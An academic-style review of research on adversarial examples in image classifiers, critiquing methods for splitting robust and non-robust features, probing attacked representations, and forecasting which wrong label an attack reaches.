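The most literal method ranks the units. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) applies the 2019 definitions of useful and robust features to single units of the layer before the output. For the attack on the dog picture, an experimenter would measure how each unit correlates with "dog" and "airplane" on clean pictures, attack the pictures, and measure again. Units whose correlation disappears or changes sign go into the non-robust part.

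Strictly applying the definition requires a separate worst-case attack for every unit, or 2,048 attacks per picture. A single attack on the network's output takes much less computation, but it changes the units that help to change that output, so a fragile unit may look robust because changing it would not have helped the attack. Goh's objection also applies to ranking, since a unit that mixes a robust shape feature with useless noise would be classed as non-robust.

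Another method uses an adversarially trained network to define which features are robust. Its units are treated as the robust features, and anything that an ordinary network can detect in a picture but the adversarially trained one cannot counts as non-robust. Springer and colleagues ran an experiment that works as a test of this kind, though they had another purpose. Using the matching method from the 2019 paper, they altered random CIFAR-10 test pictures until an ordinary network's representation of each one was similar to its representation of a second picture. They gave each altered picture the second picture's label. The altered pictures still looked like the original ones to a person.

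Another ordinary network, trained separately, gave these pictures the intended label 58.3% of the time. An adversarially trained network did so 9.93% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes. These figures measure only the networks' outputs, so a probe trained on the second network's representation might still predict the intended label slightly better than chance.

The adversarially trained network scored 41.9% on a low-resolution version of Restricted ImageNet, but this is probably not a real contradiction. Dogs make up more than half of the original categories, so if the categories are equally large, two random pictures belong to the same group about 37% of the time. A network that saw only the starting picture would therefore often give the "intended" label by coincidence.

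The comparison separates what two networks can detect, but it does not identify which units of the ordinary network belong in each part of the split.

### The information-bottleneck split

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, divide the units of a single network. They add random noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer and adjust the amount while trying to preserve the correct answer. A channel is a unit that responds to the same pattern at every position in the picture.

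The information bottleneck is the idea that a good representation Z keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and discards the rest of the input X. Formally, it maximises I(Z, Y) − β · I(Z, X), where I is mutual information and β sets how strongly to compress. The second term depends on the distribution of all possible images, which nobody can compute, so Kim and colleagues minimise a substitute:

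min over σ: − Y · log f₊( Z + σ · n ) + β · D( p(Z|X) ‖ q_σ(Z) )

Here f₊ is the rest of the network after the chosen layer, n is standard Gaussian noise, and σ contains one noise level for each channel. The network's weights stay fixed. The first term is the loss on the true label with the noise in place. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it compares each noise level σₖ with the channel's natural variation sₖ:

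D = ½ Σₖ [ sₖ²/σₖ² + log( σₖ²/sₖ² ) − 1 ]

This is zero when σₖ equals sₖ and grows as the two move apart. Once the noise levels have settled, the masking step compares each of them with a threshold T, the largest natural variance of any channel:

iₖ = 1 if σₖ² > T, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the representation by this mask gives the robust part, and multiplying by the reversed mask gives the non-robust part. The two add up to the original. The reasoning is that a channel which supports the correct answer despite heavy noise should also withstand an attack.

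The main experiments use networks that had already been adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, just under 8/255. Kim and colleagues computed the masks on clean pictures, applied them to clean and attacked representations, and let the rest of the network classify each part. The table shows how often the predicted label was the true one for VGG-16, an older convolutional network. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

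| Pictures | Whole representation | Robust part | Non-robust part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| CIFAR-10, after PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| SVHN, clean | 90.35% | 99.76% | 57.09% |
| SVHN, after PGD | 48.92% | 97.91% | 32.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 33.98% | 83.11% | 7.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, after PGD | 16.13% | 77.59% | 4.69% |

The robust part hardly changes under attack, as the theory predicts. But it also classifies clean CIFAR-10 pictures 20 points better than the network it comes from, and on Tiny-ImageNet it is more than twice as accurate. One fixed selection of channels would be very unlikely to achieve that. The extra accuracy probably comes from the true label, which enters the objective as Y. For a dog picture, the procedure looks for channels that favour "dog", and a network that receives only those channels will tend to output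 "dog" whatever the attack has done to the picture.

The divergence term in the objective pulls each channel's noise level towards that channel's natural variation, which never exceeds T. If the optimisation has converged, a channel's noise level can therefore exceed T only where more noise lowers the loss on the true label. A channel with no influence on the answer stays at its natural level, so it is classed as non-robust even though it is not fragile.

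Despite its name, the non-robust part does not lose a larger share of its accuracy under attack than the whole representation does. After PGD, it keeps 59% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on SVHN, compared with 56% and 54% for the whole representation. It is a poor classifier both before and after the attack.

Kim and colleagues then fitted new masks on the attacked pictures, kept only those on which the attack had succeeded, and checked how often the non-robust part gave the same wrong label as the full network. After PGD, agreement was 93.43% for VGG-16 and 95.06% for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and about 96% for both on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 65.84% and 63.64%. They conclude that non-robust features are highly correlated with the adversarial prediction and are the primary cause of adversarial examples.

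These are the closest published figures to the direct test, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the split itself can guarantee the result. Suppose the rest of the network is linear, so that the two parts' scores add up. After a successful attack, "airplane" leads "dog" by 1 point overall. If the robust part, selected with the help of the true label, favours "dog" by 4 points, the non-robust part has to favour "airplane" by 5, whatever the channels respond to in ordinary pictures.

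The guarantee covers only the comparison between the adversarial label and the true one. A third class can still have the highest score in the non-robust part, and this should happen more often with 200 classes than with ten. The lower agreement on Tiny-ImageNet fits this explanation but does not prove it. The networks are also not exactly linear after the chosen layer, so the sum is an approximation.

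The split also depends on β, which Kim and colleagues chose by experiment, as well as on the network. As β rises, fewer channels count as robust, and the robust part's accuracy rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, some networks' non-robust parts are more accurate than their robust parts when β is above 5.0.

A further experiment suggests that attackers can also exploit the robust channels. Kim and colleagues took the loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which seeks a small change that gives the wrong label a higher score than the true one, and added a term that strengthens the gradient through one group of channels. On CIFAR-10, the plain attack left VGG-16 with 40.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 27.4% when the added term strengthened the gradient through non-robust channels, and to 35.9% when it did so through robust channels. The non-robust channels had the larger effect, as expected,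 but using the supposedly robust channels also made the attack stronger.

Kim and colleagues also generated pictures that strongly activate each part. For attacked inputs, the pictures for the non-robust part resembled the wrong class. In one case, both the full network and the non-robust part predicted "bell pepper". They take the resemblance as evidence that non-robust features have content people can recognise, contrary to the 2019 paper. However, the networks were adversarially trained, which is known to make such pictures more recognisable, so the finding may not extend to ordinary networks.

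### The circularity problem

The problem with the bottleneck figures is a general one. The last layer of an attacked model encodes the adversarial label because the attack optimised for that. If the experimenter then uses the attacked activations, or the attack's success, to decide which units are non-robust, the test is circular because the selection already depends on the adversarial label.

For a linear output layer the arithmetic is simple. The decisive score is the lead of "airplane" over "dog", and the attack changes it by

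Σₖ ( w(airplane, k) − w(dog, k) ) · Δhₖ

where w is the weight of unit k for each class and Δhₖ is the change in its activation. Each unit thus contributes a definite amount to the shift. Take an invented network with four units, in which an attack shifts the decisive score by 5.0:

| Unit | Contribution to the shift |
|---|---|
| A | 3.0 |
| B | 1.5 |
| C | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 |

An experimenter who calls the two most-moved units "non-robust" can report that non-robust units account for 4.5 of the 5.0 points, or 90% of the shift. That figure is correct but is not evidence about non-robust features, because it would be the same whether A and B responded to faint airplane textures in real photographs or to meaningless noise. If the experimenter had chosen the two units in advance, using clean pictures, a high share would have been a finding, because the share could have ranged from 10% (C and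 D) to 90% (A and B), with an average of 50% over the six possible pairs.

Training a probe to predict the adversarial label from attacked activations does not help, because the probe will give the largest weights to the units that the attack moved most consistently. It can do this equally well for textures and for noise.

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, selected units in much this way. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them through a series of layers, along with an extra "class token" that collects information for the final answer. The team estimated each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by its gradient. They used the term "adversarial neurons" for units that ranked in the top few per cent for an attacked picture but not for its clean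 original. With a cut-off of 2%, the share of adversarial neurons in the top group peaked at 60–70% in the late layers, then fell sharply at the end of the network.

The term "adversarial neurons" is too specific for what the procedure finds, because any change of picture will make some units newly important. A photograph of an actual airplane would produce "adversarial neurons" relative to a photograph of a dog. The count measures how much the set of important units changed, not whether the newly important ones normally respond to the target class.

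The same study also shows where in the network an attacked picture starts to resemble its target, which its method did not determine in advance. The study used 500 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet pictures and a transformer with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. The attack altered each picture until its final class token resembled that of a target picture, so a strong resemblance at the end was inevitable. The attacked picture's class token stayed close to the clean one in layers 0 to 2, gradually moved away in layers 3 to 8, and turned sharply towards the target only in layers 9 to 11. A probe on an early layer would therefore have much less information about the target to read than one near the output.

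In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity in a related measurement. They tested whether a network's output weights predict how a perturbation changes the score of each class. An attack from "truck" to "car" has to raise the score for "car" relative to "truck", so they computed the correlation over the other classes only, because including these two "would trivially inflate the correlation". The correlation then measures whether the weights predict effects that the attack did not have to produce, such as a lower score for "horse" and a higher score for "ship".

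### Entangled features

Even a non-circular split would assume that robust and non-robust units respond to different things in the picture. Springer and colleagues tested this assumption. They distinguish a feature, which a network computes, from a pattern, which an image contains. A non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset that has nothing to do with the visible object. Or it might respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust feature responds to the whole dog. They call non-robust features of this second kind entangled.

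The test requires a classifier that relies on non-robust features and pictures in which only robust features are useful. If the classifier does better than chance on those pictures, its non-robust features must respond to some of the same patterns as robust features.

For the classifier, they used two versions of the relabelled training sets from 2019, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. One contained ten copies of every CIFAR-10 picture, each attacked towards a different class, so the visible object had zero correlation with the label before the attack. The other was a shifted-target set. For the test pictures, they used the matching procedure described above, but with an adversarially trained network as the reference. Changing such a network's representation of a picture requires visible changes to the picture, and the altered picture begins to look like the second picture.

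The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each column heading is the size of the perturbations used to adversarially train the reference network, where 0 means an ordinary network.

| Classifier's training pictures | Ordinary test set | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true labels | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Attacked, all ten targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
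| Attacked, shifted targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The classifier trained on all ten targets scores 21–23% on the pictures with robust features, about twice chance. This alone would not establish entanglement, because Goh showed that robust feature leakage could produce similar accuracy (23.5%).

The argument depends on the shifted-target classifier, which controls for leakage. Visible objects lead this classifier to the wrong class, so without entangled features it should score below 10% on pictures whose only useful features are robust. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. Springer and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the contribution of entangled features, since the misleading object cues must have lowered the classifier's score.

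The margin is small, and not every column is good evidence for it. The column for 0 provides none, because an ordinary reference network leaves non-robust features in the pictures. The columns for 1/16 and 1/4 have a similar problem. The attacks that built the training set could make changes of up to 0.5, so a feature that withstands changes of 1/16 or 1/4 but not 0.5 counts as non-robust in that set, and the test pictures may still contain it. The remaining evidence is the 14.3% and 13.2% in the last two columns. With 10,000 test pictures, sampling error is only about 0.3 points, but each figure comes from one trained classifier, and a second training run might differ by more than that. Adversarial training also makes a network's answers robust without guaranteeing that each unit is, so some non-robust features may remain in the pictures for these two columns as well.

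The low-resolution ImageNet results go in the same direction, with the shifted-target classifier scoring 24.4% at level 1/2 and 23.7% at level 1. Springer and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 11.1%, or one in nine. Because the groups are so uneven, a classifier would beat that figure just by guessing "dog" often, so the CIFAR-10 results are more reliable evidence.

If entanglement is real, a list of non-robust units does not isolate non-robust content. Two units can respond to the same dog's nose, one through its fine texture and the other through its place in the whole face, and a ranking would put them in different parts. An attack could then change the first unit's response without changing how a person would describe the picture. In the top row of the table, an ordinary classifier did better on pictures matched to a slightly robust network (79.9% for 1/16, and 83.7% for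 1/32, the highest of all) than on pictures matched to another ordinary one (58.3%). This suggests that much of what an ordinary network uses is also available to networks with some robustness. Dividing the units into parts can still be useful for measurement, but the amount of label information in the non-robust part does not show how much of it comes from patterns separate from the visible object.

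### Probes for human concepts

An experimenter can instead train probes to recognise simple concepts in clean images and then record the probes' outputs during an attack. This approach does not require sorting the units. Because the probes are trained only on clean images, they cannot simply learn to detect traces of the attack.

A research team tried this on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They used 2,579 training and 336 test photographs of fruit and vegetables in 36 classes. Two annotators marked concepts of colour, shape and background in each picture. The team trained a separate logistic regression for each concept at each layer to recognise the concept from that layer's activations. They then attacked pictures with repeated gradient-sign steps towards a chosen class.

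Under an attack from lemon to tomato, the output of the "sphere" probe in layer 11 rose step by step, and the output of the probe for "ovaloid", the shape of a lemon, fell. In layers 0 and 6, the "sphere" output did not change. An attack from tomato to lemon made the "sphere" output disappear. When the team attacked a lemon towards "banana", the output of the "yellow" probe stayed the same in every layer they examined, as expected if the attack changes only what distinguishes the two fruits.

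This result is attractive because it shows that the attack changes more than the network's final answer. When the attacked lemon is labeled "tomato", the network's late layers also represent it as round. The attack has not made the lemon rounder, so the direction that tracks roundness on clean pictures is both useful and fragile, even though roundness is a plainly visible property. This fits the entanglement result better than it fits the view that non-robust features are textures unfamiliar to people.

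The team had serious doubts about whether its probes measured the concepts they were named after. Some concepts were nearly equivalent to a group of classes. For example, "pulp" meant little more than "orange or lemon". The late appearance of "sphere" could be an artefact of the unfinished labelling. Attempts at more robust probes did not improve the checks. The team described its results as preliminary and its analysis as qualitative.

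The link between concepts and classes makes the test circular again, though less severely. With 36 kinds of produce, a "sphere" probe can do well by recognising tomatoes, oranges and a few other round items. This is easy in layer 11, which is close to the output. An attack that makes the network answer "tomato" would then raise the "sphere" reading merely because the probe is partly a tomato detector. The banana result can't distinguish between the two explanations, since lemons and bananas are both yellow and both explanations predict no change. A probe trained without tomatoes would be more informative. The findings also come from a handful of attacks that the team chose to show, with no average over many pictures.

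The unchanged readings in the early layers fit the transformer study by Islam and colleagues, in which attacked pictures stayed close to the originals until the middle of the network. The team suggested detecting attacks by the disagreement between early and late probes. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, instead trained a detector that relies on differences in where a vision transformer directs its attention. Its AUC exceeded 0.95 for each of six attacks, meaning that it ranked a random attacked picture above a random clean one more than 95% of the time. Such a detector shows that the attack has left a detectable trace. But it can work without distinguishing a dog misclassified as an airplane from one misclassified as a frog, so its success is no evidence that the trace contains features of either class.

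### Sparse autoencoders

Concept probes work only for concepts that someone has thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and many of these directions correspond to recognisable things. It is suited to studying superposition, the suspected tendency of networks to store more features than they have dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes superposition as a major cause of adversarial examples.

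Stevinson and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to a CLIP vision transformer with twelve layers. Each autoencoder rewrites the 768 activations of a layer in terms of 49,152 directions. The team prepared 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked pictures, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02. They first checked whether an autoencoder trained on normal data can represent attacked pictures. To do this, they replaced the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The table shows how often the network then gave the true label.

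| Pictures | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no autoencoder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, reconstructed | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked, no autoencoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked, reconstructed | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The attack nearly always still works after reconstruction, so the dictionary must capture most of what makes the network err. In layer 11 the autoencoder removes some of the attack, but it also damages clean pictures. However, an accuracy of 1% shows only that the network is still wrong, not that it still gives the same wrong label. The table would look the same if the reconstruction changed half of the wrong "airplane" labels to "ship", also wrongly.

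The team then compared the number of active directions in clean, attacked and randomly noisy pictures, the strength of their activity, and the overlap between the active sets. They present this as a feasibility study. None of these measures takes into account what each direction responds to. Testing the adversarial label would require finding the directions that respond to airplanes in clean pictures, then checking whether they become active when an attack makes the network classify a dog as an airplane.

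*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses most of the tools needed for that test, but on a different problem. Despite its title, the paper studies blur and random noise, which don't target a particular wrong label. It applies the network's output layer to the class token at every intermediate layer to show how the predicted class develops through the network. After fine-tuning on corrupted pictures, the correct class appeared at an earlier layer. But in the sparse autoencoders, the similarity between a picture's active directions before and after corruption had nearly the same distribution in the original and the fine-tuned network. Applied to PGD, the layer-by-layer readout could show where the prediction changes from "dog" to "airplane", although PGD would again, by construction, produce a switch in the final layers.

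## Forecasting which label an untargeted attack will reach

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the label it reaches is not set in advance. A forecaster can try to predict it using only the clean picture.

If non-robust features determine which label an untargeted attack reaches, a dog picture that happens to contain faint cat patterns should tend to be classified as a cat after the attack. Forecasting the label from the unattacked picture tests this and avoids the circularity of reading activations that the attack has already changed. But a forecast can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with faint patterns, so its accuracy means little unless we know how accurate a forecast could be without using them.

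### The distance to each wrong class

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, describes finding the easiest wrong label by running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the least difficult one. This takes a lot of computation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows how to estimate that label from the network's scores and gradients.

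Let f_k(x) be the network's score for class k on the clean picture x, and let y be the true class. For a small perturbation δ, each score changes by roughly its gradient times δ. Class k therefore ties with the true class when

f_k(x) + ∇f_k(x) · δ = f_y(x) + ∇f_y(x) · δ

or, after rearranging, when

( ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x) ) · δ = f_y(x) − f_k(x)

For a δ of fixed length, the left side is largest when δ points along the difference of the two gradients, and it then equals the length of δ times the norm of that difference. The shortest δ that produces a tie therefore has length

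d_k = ( f_y(x) − f_k(x) ) / ‖ ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x) ‖₂

The forecast is the class with the smallest d_k. In an invented example, the true class has a score of 5 and there are two wrong classes, B and C:

| Class | Score | Gap to the true class | Norm of gradient difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

B is the runner-up, but the attack should reach C. C starts further behind and gains on the true class four times as fast.

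*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) draws the same distinction between a gap in the network's output scores and a distance in the space of pictures. A forecaster who always names the runner-up uses only the gap. This shortcut is exact if all the denominators are equal. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses a version of the shortcut inside the representation, where the output layer's weight vectors replace the gradients. It finds that using score gaps instead of exact distances barely changes its results. However, it aims to detect pictures that are easy to attack, which requires a good estimate of the smallest distance but not the name of the nearest class.

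The formula has to match the attack's size limit. For an ℓ∞ limit, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the norm in the denominator with the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which can change the forecast. Suppose two wrong classes have the same score gap and gradient differences of the same Euclidean length, but the first difference is concentrated in one colour value and the second is spread evenly over all 3,072. The two classes are equally far away under an ℓ2 limit, but the second is about 55 times closer under an ℓ∞ limit, because the attack can change every value by the full amount allowed.

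Networks are not linear, so the forecast can fail. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives an exact expression for the distance along a fixed direction, which adds the linear approximation's error for each class to the score gap. In the example above, an error of half a point in B's favour would cut its distance from 2 to 1 and produce a tie with C. DeepFool reduces these errors by recalculating the scores and gradients after every step, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) instead searches for the nearest boundary point of each wrong class and keeps the closest. Both methods run the network on altered pictures, so they are closer to carrying out an attack than forecasting one.

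PGD may also pass over the nearest class. It normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

∇L = Σ_k p_k · ( ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x) )

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, derive a similar formula and conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at the classes most similar to the picture. Their version omits the true-class gradient on the assumption that the network labels clean data perfectly. If that meant a probability of exactly 1, every p_k would be zero and the attack would have no gradient to follow, but the omission does not affect the weights on the wrong classes.

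These weights fall exponentially with the score gap. In the example, B has a probability of 0.245 and C 0.090. Multiplying these by the gradient norms gives a pull of 0.12 for B and 0.18 for C. A class D with a gap of 10 and a gradient norm of 20 would be the nearest class, at a distance of 0.5, but its pull on the first step would be about 300 times weaker than C's, so PGD would probably go to C. If the size limit is generous, PGD can also continue past the first boundary it crosses, into the region of another class whose score rises faster.

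### Where attacks land

Untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 have reached some wrong labels much more often than others. When *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tabulated the wrong labels from an untargeted attack on MNIST's handwritten digits, 53.5% of the 4s had become 9s, 39.3% of the 0s had become 6s and 33.0% of the 1s had become 7s. An even spread over the nine wrong labels would give 11% each. When Hou and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD against an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, almost half of the dogs became cats and over 40% of the cats became dogs.

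These pairs also appear in networks that should rely much less on non-robust features, so an attack that changes a dog's label to cat is not, on its own, evidence that shared non-robust features determined the label. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, used an automatically tuned version of PGD to examine 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. Averaged over the networks, the table of true classes against adversarial labels had only a few large entries and was largely symmetric. The networks confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks. They also confused planes with ships, deer with frogs, and deer with birds, which the team attributes to similar backgrounds.

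Schwinn and colleagues also found that the attack itself narrows the range of labels. They designed a loss that adds random noise to the network's scores so that the attack explores more directions, and it did better than earlier losses on all 19 networks. For one network, adding the noise cut accuracy under attack from 18.13% to 7.54%, so the same attack without noise had missed a reachable wrong label for about a tenth of the test images.

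*On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) gives the most direct figures for the runner-up rule. It attacked a ResNet-50 trained on Places-365, a set of scene photographs in 365 classes. The adversarial label was the runner-up on the clean picture in 41.10% of cases after an untargeted attack with a single gradient-sign step, and in 65.79% after DeepFool. Guessing at random among the wrong classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. DeepFool moves the picture toward the nearest boundary, so the remaining third presumably includes many pictures like the invented example, in which a lower-ranked class is closer than the runner-up.

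In a much larger study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) used seven networks, including two vision transformers, and 19,025 ImageNet pictures that all seven classified correctly. With PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, they produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one attacked. The wrong label was among the fooled network's top three classes for the clean picture in 59.6% of cases, and among its top five in 71.1%. Because the true class ranks first, the top three and top five include only two and four of the 999 wrong classes.

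The team also used ImageNet's hierarchy to check how often the wrong label belonged to the same group as the true one. The last column below gives the share expected if the labels had been spread evenly over all wrong classes.

| Group | Classes | Wrong label in the same group | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
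| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Mechanisms were an exception, since their wrong labels were almost never other mechanisms. Even so, 63.8% of those labels were among the second network's top five for the clean image. The clean ranking therefore predicts the wrong label well even when category similarity does not, and a baseline that uses only the source class or its category would be too weak.

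These figures come from targeted attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues counted a result as untargeted when the second network gave a wrong label other than the target. They also allowed PGD to change each colour value by up to 38/255, almost ten times the common limit of 4/255, to obtain many such examples. Different networks can make different mistakes on the same attacked image, so the attacked network's labels might follow its clean ranking more closely or less closely than the second network's did. Still, the attacks often pushed the second network into a class it had already ranked highly, as one might expect if the perturbation acted on it as a general disturbance.

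Sometimes the attack determines the label almost regardless of the picture. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks ImageNet networks with a small image filter (5 by 5 pixels in the reported case) optimised on 1,000 pictures. At the weaker of two settings, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet ended in "window screen", and no other class received more than 1.6%. At the stronger setting, "swing" led with 20.1%, followed by "mountain bike" with 10.4%, and the top five classes at the two settings did not overlap. The filter may leave a mesh-like texture that the network classifies as a window screen. A forecaster who knew only the attack and its setting could have guessed "window screen" every time at the weaker setting and been right on 39% of the successes. A fair baseline therefore has to include how often each label occurs under the attack being tested.

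### Forecasts from the geometry of classes

Stevinson and colleagues come closest to predicting an attack's effects from the network's internal geometry. In their account, a network that represents many classes in few dimensions has to let the classes' weight vectors overlap. Raising the score for one class then also raises or lowers others, an effect they call interference. They trained vision transformers with a bottleneck of m numbers just before the output layer for k classes, and varied m. For each successful attack from a source class s to a class t, they computed two lists with one entry per class c:

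- the interference predicted from the weights alone, w_c · (w_t − w_s)
- the effect of the actual perturbation on the class's score, ∇f_c(x) · δ

The table gives the average correlation between the lists, over five training runs, for an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

| Dataset | m/k = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

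The weights predict the side effects of an attack well when the bottleneck is tight, but the networks with the tightest bottleneck on CIFAR-10 were only 58.7% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 89.3% for the widest. At the widest setting, the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Networks without a bottleneck gave similar results. Under light weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.14. It reached 0.79 only when a much heavier penalty had reduced the representation to about eight effective dimensions.

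The experimenter also needs to know the adversarial label t to compute the first list, so a high correlation does not show that anyone could have forecast t from the clean picture.

The same geometry could be used to forecast the label. In a purely linear network, the overlap between weight vectors helps to determine the denominator of the distance formula, and the score gap can be calculated from the clean picture. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts developed similar patterns of overlap, with "cat" closer to "dog", for example, so part of such a forecast might carry over to a new network. Gorton and Lewis measured about twice as much interference overall in non-robust models as in robust ones, but that would not be enough for a forecast, because an average over all pairs of features does not show which wrong class is nearest. Whether interference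 causes the vulnerability is a separate question, which requires intervention.

### The gain from non-robust features

A forecaster may know the source class S, the network's clean scores C and the picture's robust features R. The non-robust features N are of interest only if they improve the forecast of the adversarial label A beyond what S, C and R already allow. Conditional mutual information expresses this in bits:

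I( N ; A | S, C, R ) = H( A | S, C, R ) − H( A | S, C, R, N )

Here H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the forecaster knows the items after the bar. The baseline should include robust features because an attack may change the label of a dog with visibly cat-like ears to "cat" for reasons unrelated to faint patterns.

Taken literally, this definition has an awkward consequence. Ten scores with many decimal places are almost a fingerprint of the picture. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out from them which picture it was and derive all its other features, so N would add nothing in any experiment. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by counting only the information that a chosen family of probes can use. One trains a probe on the baseline and a second probe on the baseline plus the new features, and the drop in cross-entropy loss estimates the gain.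 The first probe receives zeros in place of the new features, so both have the same number of inputs. In terms of accuracy on pictures the probes have not seen, the gain is

Gain = accuracy( S, C, R, N ) − accuracy( S, C, R )

Both probes must include the baseline. Suppose the baseline alone reaches 60% accuracy, the non-robust features alone reach 55%, and the two together reach 65%. Subtracting the first accuracy from the second would make the non-robust features appear worthless, even though adding them to the baseline raises accuracy by five percentage points.

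Suppose the runner-up rule forecasts 60% of adversarial labels correctly, and a probe with the non-robust features added gets 65%. The features account for at most 5 points of that accuracy, an eighth of the 40% that the rule missed, even though 65% is high for ten classes. They may account for less, because the runner-up rule is only part of the baseline. A probe trained on the source class, all ten scores and the robust features might reach 63% without any non-robust features, which would leave them 2 points. If it reached 65%, the non-robust features would add nothing to accuracy.

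The comparison also needs enough test pictures to distinguish a real gain from chance. Out of 1,000 pictures, the better forecast might correct 150 of the rule's errors and introduce 100 new ones. The net gain of 50 is about three times the variation expected by chance (√250, or about 16). With 100 pictures and the same proportions, the net gain and the chance variation are both 5.

A gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy can be quite small in bits. Suppose the attack reaches the runner-up class in 60% of cases and the third-ranked class in the rest, and the baseline forecast uses only these rates. The forecaster's uncertainty is then 0.97 bits. Now suppose the non-robust features divide the pictures into two equal halves, and the attack reaches the runner-up 75% of the time in one half and 45% in the other. In the second half, the forecaster switches to the third-ranked class and is right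 55% of the time. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but uncertainty falls only to 0.90 bits. If the runner-up's shares had been 70% and 50%, accuracy would have stayed at 60% although the features still supplied 0.03 bits, so both measures are worth reporting.

None of the studies above of which labels attacks reach measures this gain. For instance, Ozbulak and colleagues report how often the label is among the top five classes, but not whether anything else about the picture would have predicted it more precisely.

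Even a careful result would need interpretation, because an ordinary network computes its clean scores partly from non-robust features. If faint cat patterns in a dog picture make "cat" the runner-up, the baseline already reflects those patterns, so the measured gain could be zero even though the patterns decided the label. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the comparison without the clean scores. If the non-robust features add 15 points to a baseline of source class and robust features, but nothing once the scores are included, the scores already contain any information about the label that the probe could get from the features.

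## Transfer to other models as a measure of feature content

Two networks trained separately on the same photographs start from different random weights and usually process the pictures in a different order. If a perturbation built on one network also fools the other, it has probably changed something that both learned from the data. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network's weights should fail on the other. Transfer can therefore measure feature content. Unlike retraining, it gives a result for each picture. It also avoids the circularity of reading the attacked model's own activations, because the attack never used the second network.

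### Learnability and transfer

Ilyas and colleagues used this reasoning in 2019 to explain why attacks transfer between models. If two networks rely on the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. To test this, they trained five architectures on the shifted-target set they had built by attacking a ResNet-50. They also measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture.

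Architectures that scored higher on ordinary test photographs after training on the shifted-target set were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. The pattern was the same when the team, at Nakkiran's suggestion, counted a transfer only if the second network gave the attacker's target label.

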